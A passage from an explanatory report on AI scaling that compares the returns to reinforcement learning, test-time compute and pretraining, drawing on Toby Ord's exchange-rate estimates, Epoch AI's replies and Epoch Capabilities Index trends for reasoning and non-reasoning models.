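Most of the experiments so far used small or openly available models. Leading developers know how their own models respond to RL and test-time compute, but publish few of the results. One exception is OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, which charts the model's pass@1 on AIME against RL compute and, separately, against test-time compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used the two charts to estimate a rate of exchange, meaning how much more RL a developer needs to match a given increase in test-time compute.

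### Two slopes on a logarithmic axis

Both charts have a logarithmic axis for compute, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points lie close to straight lines of the form

score = a + s × log₁₀ C

where C is compute and s is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. Ord warns in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay published by Forethought, that progress on such a chart looks healthier than it is, because each further step costs ten times as much as the last.

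In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord reads each chart as covering a hundredfold range of compute. Across that range, extra test-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Extra RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which Ord treats as half the test-time rate, or 15 points. At that rate, RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to produce the same 60-point gain as a hundredfold increase in test-time compute.

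Multiplying test-time compute by x improves performance as much as multiplying RL compute by x², so tripling test-time compute matches about a tenfold increase in RL compute.

Small errors in reading the charts change the answer greatly because the slope is used in an exponent. With a slope of 16.5 instead of 15, the answer is about 4,300-fold. A slope of 18 gives about 2,200-fold, and a slope of 14 gives about 19,000-fold. OpenAI's announcement left the numbers off the compute axes. In a November version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reproduced a later OpenAI copy of the charts that labels relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range, but the absolute amounts remain secret.

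Ord presumes that the straight lines are the middle of an S-curve, like those Khatri and colleagues fitted. Results from other models give some support to his estimate of the test-time slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, improved at about the same rate on another version of AIME, as did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Ord notes that for other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80 percent or improve more slowly.

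The slope also depends on how a developer uses the test-time compute. According to OpenAI, o1 scored 74 percent on AIME with one answer per problem, 83 percent with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93 percent when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. That is only about 5 or 6 points per tenfold increase in compute. The gain is smaller than from longer reasoning partly because o1 was already near the top of the scale, but a rate measured on longer reasoning still does not apply to repeated sampling.

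### Checks on o3 and GPT-5

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a longer RL curve, which covers o1 over three orders of magnitude of compute and o3 over one more. The AIME score rises from about 26 to 88 percent, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to Ord's figure. Epoch AI argues that the compute axis must show RL compute, not total training compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart already scores about 25 percent with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training would probably fail at AIME.

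However, if OpenAI also improved its RL methods or training problems between o1 and o3, part of the gain along the curve came from those improvements rather than from compute. Increasing compute with the same methods and problems would then have produced a shallower slope.

Ord also checked his rate against the number of tokens each model uses. By his rate, if o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, it should reach the same scores with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ord says this would fit his rate if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. But he had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the GPT-5 results can't be used to test the rate.

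According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, better pretraining did not cause the savings in tokens, but better post-training data and methods could have.

Other companies' base models and reasoning models perform about as well as OpenAI's, so Ord infers that their RL scales no better. This is weaker evidence, since companies can reach similar scores with different amounts of RL.

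### Adding pretraining to the comparison

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord combined his rate with two older estimates, one from Andy Jones's 2021 research on board games and one that Epoch AI published in 2023. Both suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in test-time compute, an exponent of 1.5. Ord's rate between test-time compute and RL is an exponent of 2, and multiplying the two gives an exponent of 3 between pretraining and RL. A hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step between numbered GPT models up to GPT-4, would then be worth a millionfold increase in RL.

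Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is much less certain than the comparison between RL and test-time compute. It combines exponents from different tasks and different kinds of model, and errors in them multiply. Changing only the RL slope, from 14 to 18 points, lowers the estimate from 2.7 million to 100,000. The claim would also be hard to test on AIME, because six tenfold increases at 15 points each would cover nearly the whole scale.

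The calculation also treats the gains from pretraining and RL as independent, although pretraining affects how much a model gains from RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and the same number of RL steps. Versions with lower loss on Cursor's code earned higher rewards after RL. The test covered only three versions of one model, but it was closer to commercial scale than Shen and colleagues' experiments and its result agrees with theirs. A developer who shifts resources from pretraining to RL may therefore lose some of the benefit of RL.

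### One bit per chain of thought

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a separate reason to expect poor returns from RL. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. As the model gets better at predicting text, each token provides less information, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. The Chinchilla law gives a similar figure, a loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token.

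In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model produces a whole chain of thought before it receives any information about success. If it succeeds with probability p, the reward carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half. When p is 1 or 99 percent, H is only 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

The first version of DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so it received less than one bit of reward per 10,000 tokens. Pretraining provides about 30,000 bits for the same number of tokens. The ratio of bits to tokens is even worse for agents. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guesses that o3 produces about a million output tokens when attempting a task at the limit of its ability, for which it receives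 at most one bit of reward.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord acknowledges, and the limit for pretraining is particularly generous. Of Chinchilla's 2.8 bits per token, about 2.4 are uncertainty that even an ideal predictor would have. The remaining 0.4 or so reflect patterns that the model could still learn. Counting only those bits shrinks the gap by a factor of about eight, but RL is still thousands of times behind.

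A more serious difficulty with counting bits is that some are far more useful than others, so the count is a poor predictor of how much capability a model will gain. Ord himself contrasts bits that record the exact wording of a hasty online comment with bits that record whether an attempt at a task succeeded. DeepSeek brought R1 to about the level of o1 with very little information from rewards, plus some fine-tuning on examples. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 200 million attempts and at most 200 million bits of reward, or 25 megabytes.

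Nor does a low amount of information per token explain the shallow slope of the RL curve. In the online discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a commenter called Jacob pointed out that if RL needs F times as much compute for the same learning, the line becomes

score = a + s × log₁₀(C/F) = (a − s × log₁₀ F) + s × log₁₀ C

The constant F lowers the line but leaves its slope s unchanged. The slope becomes shallower only if RL grows less efficient as training continues.

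Ord accepted the point and suggested that longer chains of thought could have this effect. During R1's training, chains grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If chain length is proportional to the number of training steps n, total compute grows as n², so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of n would then have half the slope when plotted against compute. Jacob noted that, more generally, if the length grows as n^k, the slope falls by a factor of k + 1.

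This mechanism explains a factor of 2 between RL and pretraining, whereas Ord's rates imply a factor of 3. Jacob guessed that the true factor is between 1.5 and 2. If so, a hundredfold increase in pretraining would match a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in RL, rather than the millionfold increase that Ord's rates imply. Developers could also improve the slope by limiting chain length.

Developers can also extract more information from each attempt, for example by giving partial credit, as Sun and colleagues did with their robot puzzles. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another method for attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to give similar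 probabilities without the hint. This corrects the mistake directly, whereas one wrong call among hundreds would barely affect the final reward.

Ord suspects that the main effect of learning from so little information is that a model's gains are narrow. Pretraining on everything people write improves a model in thousands of subjects its developer never considered, while RL improves it in the subjects the developer chose. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics did little for programming or science, which fits this view.

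### Why the early gains were cheap

RL can be a good use of compute even when its slope is shallow. If the score is a + s × log₁₀ C, one more unit of compute adds about s/(2.3C), so extra compute helps most when a developer has used little. Ord's exponents imply that a tenfold increase in RL compute raises capability a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If a developer has used only 1 percent as much compute on RL as on pretraining, the next unit still raises capability 33 times as much in RL as it would in pretraining. This advantage disappears once RL compute reaches a third of pretraining compute.

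The same reasoning implies that the best split of a fixed compute budget is proportional to each method's slope. In Tremlett and Ord's *Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord suggested a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and test-time compute. He expects pretraining's share to fall as good text runs out. His ratio would give RL a quarter of training compute. This is close to the 20 to 28 percent that Shen and colleagues calculated for chess, though the two calculations have so little in common that the agreement may be a coincidence.

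The starting amount also determines the effect on the total bill. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r):

| RL compute before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

On Ord's rate, every row buys the same improvement, equivalent to using about three times as many tokens per answer.

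In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI's figures for early reasoning models are mostly consistent with this. Epoch estimates that R1's RL used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Khatri and colleagues' estimate for R1-Zero is less than a fifth as large, so estimates are uncertain even for a developer that discloses more than most. The share was below 1 percent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both models had first learned from chains of thought written by other reasoning models, which may have reduced the RL they needed.

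OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for o1's RL. It has said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean RL compute. In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. But in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The chart had no numbers, and Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had reached that ratio by November.

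The evidence for 2026 is patchy. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that post-training for Cursor's Composer 1.5 used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. This does not show what share of compute goes to RL at companies that pay for their own pretraining. Ord estimated in February that leading developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute. He thought they could afford a further tenfold increase, because OpenAI had already pretrained GPT-4.5 with ten times the usual compute.

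The same amount of compute can cost more in RL than in pretraining. When Epoch AI estimates training costs, it assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in RL, where models spend much of the time generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit of compute costs twice as much in RL.

Ord estimated that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which no developer could afford. In his October essay, Ord allowed for one more tenfold increase in RL compute before further scaling became expensive. In the November version, he allowed for one or two.

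### Better methods and cheaper answers

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most detailed published reply to Ord. Epoch AI agrees that, on tasks a model can already do with enough reasoning, more test-time compute is often more cost-effective than more RL. It objects that Ord's figure of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts without numbers on their axes, and that such curves often depend on details outsiders cannot see. Ord's November version includes a copy with labelled axes but adds no data points.

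Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better methods can change the slope. It cites experiments, at a much smaller scale than o1, in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm. If OpenAI doubled its RL slope from 15 to 30 points, it would match the slope for test-time compute, and the required increase in RL compute would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL early on, when it was a small part of training costs, and it probably has more efficient methods and better training problems now. However, Epoch AI has no measurement of the current slope at a leading developer, so its objection gives reason to distrust Ord's figure but doesn't provide a replacement.

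The remaining disagreement is about how the cost of long answers changes over time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI estimates that the general trend is a fall of very roughly 5 to 10 times per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

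Epoch AI warns that the trend may overstate the ability of small models, which are often trained to imitate larger ones and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. The FrontierMath comparison also cannot isolate the effect of RL, because the two models may differ in size, pretraining and methods as well. At Ord's rate, using RL alone to cut token use by a factor of 8.6 would take about 74 times as much RL.

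Ord had already allowed for falling costs in the discussion of his essay, but he thinks longer reasoning will use up the savings. If customers pay no more per question, developers can lengthen the reasoning only as fast as tokens get cheaper, which he estimated at about threefold per year. He noted that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and few could pay $1,000 for a model that thinks a thousand times longer. Another participant replied that RL lets models complete longer and more valuable tasks, for which customers will pay much more. Ord found that plausible for some business uses, such as programming, but remained sceptical.

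### Tasks that more tokens cannot reach

The forecaster Eli Lifland questions whether a single rate can describe the difference between two models. His timeline model treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as equivalent to 10,000 times more training compute. At Ord's rates, GPT-4 could match GPT-5 with a millionfold increase in test-time compute if the step came entirely from pretraining, or a hundredfold increase if it came entirely from RL.

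METR's measurements suggest that the rate of exchange depends on the difficulty of the task and has no finite value beyond a certain difficulty. METR plotted each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, against the number of tokens it used. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, levels off at a horizon of around 10 minutes, while GPT-5 exceeds two hours. For ten-minute tasks, GPT-5 looks slightly more expensive than GPT-4o, although Lifland thinks the chart overstates its cost. For two-hour tasks, no practical amount of test-time compute would let GPT-4o catch up.

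Lifland admits this is simplified, because a model has some chance of success at every length of task. Repeated attempts might take GPT-4o somewhat further, but on long tasks the number needed soon becomes impractical. He also cites a smaller example, from difficult software problems, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two months earlier. Opus used a fifth of the tokens, though each token cost up to 1.7 times as much. He expects the saving would have been much larger if Sonnet had had to match Opus's best score.

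Ord responded to the same objection when a commenter observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would level off at different scores, however much test-time compute they had. He agreed that RL lets models make use of much longer reasoning, but argued that most of RL's benefit comes from this longer reasoning, which requires extra compute for every answer.

His evidence is in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, also from October 2025. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier Claude model that he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different reasoning lengths and read off what it would score with as few tokens as the older model used. The gain at that length he credited to RL, and the rest to longer reasoning:

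| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice version of AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI researchers had earlier switched off the newer model's reasoning and, from the result, attributed about half of the gain to each cause. Ord objected that even with reasoning off, the newer model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's.

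The shares in the table are a better guide to who pays for the gain than to what caused it. Without RL, the older model probably could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively, so the 28 points on MATH required both RL and longer reasoning. Someone calculating the cost of an answer can correctly credit those points to test-time compute, but a forecaster who concluded that RL added only 6 points would be wrong about what happens if developers stop increasing RL.

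RL doesn't have to make answers longer, either. Cursor subtracts a penalty from Composer 2's reward that grows with the effort x, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The penalty for each additional unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as effort x rises. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty for the hundredth unit is a tenth of that for the first. The model therefore has a strong incentive to be brief on easy tasks and a weaker one on hard tasks. Cursor reports that the model learned to save effort by making several tool calls at once. During the same training, both the average score and the best result among several attempts improved. This suggests that RL extended what the model could do, even with a penalty on length, but Cursor did not publish a curve that separates the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning.

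## What capability indexes show before and after reasoning models

Each developer's published curves cover only its own models on a few tests. To see whether RL and longer reasoning changed the pace of progress more generally, researchers have to compare many developers' models over several years. Capability indexes allow this by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale. No single benchmark is suitable, because older models score zero on tests hard enough for current ones, and the best current models get nearly everything right on older tests.

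### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed with funding from Google DeepMind. They give every model m a capability C_m and every benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and choose these numbers so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the real scores:

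score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope is high when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because scores then climb quickly once a model reaches that level. In the original fit, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5.

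Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks together. Two models that never took the same test still share a scale, because the scores of other models that took both tests show which was harder. The formula fits equally well if all the capabilities and difficulties shift or stretch together, so only differences between models are meaningful. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

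The fit does not use compute, loss or release dates, so any rise in the index with them is a finding rather than an assumption. But the fit also does not account for test-time compute. Epoch AI scored o1 at its high reasoning setting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking, so a higher score may come from RL, longer answers or both.

The index's largest simplification is that it describes each model with one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge cannot be strictly accurate. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. A rebuilt version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), splits capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. By its estimates,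 models have passed every group of humans on the scientific axis, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence.

### Fourteen points a year instead of six

In September 2026, Epoch AI drew two straight lines through the models that had set ECI records. The line through ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The line through thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14.

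The reasoning line starts higher than the non-reasoning line and rises faster. The gap was about 4.7 points when o1-mini came out and 8.3 points at the end of February 2025, the last date that both lines cover. If reasoning had added the same amount to every model's score, the lines would be parallel. However, developers were also increasing RL compute during these months, so the growing gap does not show that better base models gain more from RL.

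Another possibility is that reasoning models brought a single jump, after which progress returned to its earlier pace. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, raised this possibility. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term, but o3 alone might have accounted for the faster rate. Later ECI scores count against this explanation. The record rose from 147.1 with o3 in April 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 13 points a year, with no sign of a return to the earlier pace of 6 points a year.

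In its November 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extending Epoch AI's reasoning line to 12 November gives a predicted score of 168.0, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 was just inside the top of the expected range.

Some of that excess may come from changes in the scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.1 had 166 by late October. GPT-6 Astra had 169 by November. Epoch AI refits every score whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change without any new results for that model. New results for these two models could also have raised their scores. Either way, a change of two or three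 points is large relative to a six-point excess over the trend.

### Two versions of one base model

The two lines compare different models from different years, so better base models could explain part of the difference. A cleaner comparison takes two models that developers built from the same base, only one of which received RL for long reasoning. These are Epoch AI's scores for three such pairs, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

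| Without long reasoning | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | 5.5 |

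The evidence for a shared base is strongest for DeepSeek's models. Epoch AI calculates R1's training compute by adding the later stages to V3's pretraining run. It also treats Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Kimi K2 with extra post-training. The two Qwen models have the same name, size and release date in Epoch AI's data, which makes a shared base very likely but does not prove it.

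The intervals within each pair do not overlap. At the old rate of 6 points a year, each gain equals about a year of progress, yet DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3. The three gains are similar, although the starting scores range over more than seven points. This is consistent with a constant shift, at least among these 2025 models, but the intervals are wide enough that the true gains could differ by several points. The early Thinking version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash brought a much smaller gain, from 135.2 to 136.2, and the intervals overlap heavily.

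These comparisons don't measure the whole effect of post-training, because the models in the left-hand columns had all been post-trained already, possibly with some RL. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 137.1, which is 4 points above the original V3 and 2.6 below R1, although Epoch AI's compute estimate assumes that both versions of V3 share the same pretraining run. If the table used the March version as the starting point, RL for long reasoning would appear to have added less than half as much. The intervals for the two versions of V3 overlap, so part of the improvement between them may be noise.

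More RL on a model that already reasons can add a similar amount. Epoch AI assumes that xAI used the same pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4 and gave Grok 4 ten times as much RL. The score rose 7.8 points, from 139.1 for Grok 3 to 146.9 for Grok 4. This comparison is less certain than the DeepSeek one because the assumption about pretraining rests partly on a slide from xAI's launch event.

METR's tests suggest that the index may overstate R1's gain on longer practical tasks. Under the rule that 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, R1's 6.6-point gain should have made its horizon about 2.5 times as long as V3's. In the METR results that Epoch AI lists, the horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 for R1, a factor of 1.5. Both estimates are very uncertain (9 to 34 minutes for V3 and 13 to 51 for R1), so the results do not rule out a larger gain.

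### GPT-4.5 and o1

The best-known comparison between a larger pretraining run and RL is between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, two months after o1, and was the last model on Epoch AI's non-reasoning line. It scored 137.6 (134.9–139.4), while o1 scored 142.7 (140.9–143.7). Even o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, scored 136.6, about the same as GPT-4.5.

Differences in RL and test-time compute could explain why the model with the better base appears less capable. GPT-4.5 had no RL for long reasoning, and OpenAI never released a reasoning version of it.

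GPT-4.5 looks like a success for pretraining when compared with GPT-4o, an earlier non-reasoning model. It scored 8.3 points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a larger gain than R1 made over V3. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base, then RL and longer reasoning added 13.3 points to the same starting model. SemiAnalysis also reports that GPT-5 used that base. If so, its 20.6-point gain over GPT-4o would amount to more than three years of progress at the old rate without a new pretraining run.

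Outsiders know too little about the compute to turn this into a reliable exchange rate. Ord puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at ten times the usual amount, but Epoch AI's data give no figure for GPT-4.5 or o1. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, but it inferred this from benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular. GPT-4.5 probably also had better data and post-training than GPT-4o, so the 8.3 points are probably not due to compute alone.

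### When progress sped up

The acceleration seems to have begun before the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, which is evidence against their having caused it. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to ECI records from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best date for the bend was 8 April 2024. Progress went from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before any reasoning model was available.

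The existence of a bend was fairly well supported. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the bent line scored better than a straight one 90 percent of the time on one standard criterion (AIC) and about 80 percent of the time on a stricter one (BIC). Epoch AI analysed METR's time horizons in the same way and found that their growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, a much better match for the arrival of o1.

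The April date is weaker evidence against reasoning models than it first appears. Epoch AI required the two parts of its fitted line to meet, so the line cannot show a sudden jump. If scores did jump in September, the line has to bend earlier to reach the new level. For example, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, when extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September followed by faster progress.

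Still, progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the highest Epoch AI score among these models rose by only 1.4 points. By GPT-4.5, less than eleven months later, it had risen by another 10 points, or about 11 points a year. This change isn't visible in the average of 6 points a year. Long chains of thought cannot explain the speedup directly, although developers might have used RL or the outputs of reasoning models to improve some of the later non-reasoning models.

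The early scores are too uncertain to show whether progress among non-reasoning models accelerated. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scored 4 points lower than the original. If the original's true score was near the bottom of its interval, most of the flat period disappears, along with much of the apparent acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the timing differently, by checking which of eight kinds of curve best predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors over the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But for each measure,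 several gradually accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the results do not establish a sudden break.

The same report warns that "reasoning" refers to several changes that happened within a few months. Developers gave models more test-time compute, used more RL in post-training and had them write out reasoning tokens. A trend over time cannot separate the effects of these changes. Comparing pairs of models with the same base removes differences in pretraining, but it still does not separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers.

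### Whether the benchmarks favour reasoning models

A capability index might exaggerate the general effect of RL, because RL works best where a program can check the answer, and benchmarks also need answers that are easy to mark. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted.

A fourth measure, which Epoch AI built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning code with no outside tools and only five attempts to submit a working program, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. The results include only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

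Developers can also train specifically for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI limits this problem by running many of the tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it says some models may still look more capable than they are. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. All three pairs in the table are open-weight models, so their gains may be a poor guide to how much RL improves closed models.

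The domain scores show that progress can be uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering when Lee analysed it. Fable 5.1 scored lower on the overall index but higher in software engineering, at 167. A forecaster interested in automated programming would therefore have ranked the two models differently from one who looked only at the overall index.

Performance on work that requires judgement is even harder to infer from the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart describe an earlier round of 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, which had the same overall result. High index scores therefore do not guarantee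 good work of this kind. Nobody ran the same tasks on models from 2023 and 2024, so these tests cannot show whether such work improved faster after reasoning models arrived.

### Signs that pretraining still matters

Non-reasoning models, which don't write a long chain of thought before answering, have kept improving. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 points in December 2024, and Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025. Kimi K2 scored 3 points higher than GPT-4.5, though the intervals around their scores overlap. These models may still work through steps in the answer itself, so their scores don't measure what a model can do without any written working.

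Kimi K2 improved on DeepSeek-V3 without using more training compute. Epoch AI estimates about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3. The improvement must therefore come from better data, a better design or better post-training, but the scores don't distinguish between these. If much of it came from pretraining, loss could still be linked to capability even though raw compute no longer predicts either.

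Training compute is a poor predictor of capability across companies. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 3 used more than a hundred times as much training compute as Kimi K2, yet it scored 1.5 points lower. The two models were released only about three months apart. Differences in data and methods should produce some scatter, though this case is extreme, and RL for long reasoning is not the obvious cause. A larger training run can still help a single developer, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

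The gap between quick answers and long reasoning may have grown, based on the score of a more recent model. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 on the Epoch AI index, 15 points below GPT-5.5, which came out two weeks earlier. The trend line for non-reasoning models, extended to that month, gives about 143. If the Instant model answers mostly without long reasoning, as its name suggests, quick answers have kept improving at about the old rate while reasoning models have improved faster. One model is weak evidence, though, and the two may differ in size or pretraining.

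It is equally hard to tell what larger pretraining runs have achieved in 2026. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that GPT-5's base model was not substantially better than its predecessors', and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected better returns from RL. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This shows that pretraining was still part of OpenAI's strategy, but the announcement does not give the amount of compute used or how much each stage contributed.

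The size of GPT-6 Astra's improvement also depends on the index. In Lee's figures, it was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses a different set of tests, gave both models 61 points and put Fable 5.1 ahead with 66. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects, but did worse on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. It also used about 10 percent fewer output tokens, so longer answers do not explain its gains.

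Leading developers could resolve much of this by publishing each base model's loss on a common text and separate figures for pretraining and RL compute, but they publish neither. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one participant pointed out that little compute data exists for closed models, particularly recent ones. Those models set the records, so forecasters have the least information about the pretraining of the models that matter most to their forecasts.

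## Timeline models that convert new methods into effective compute

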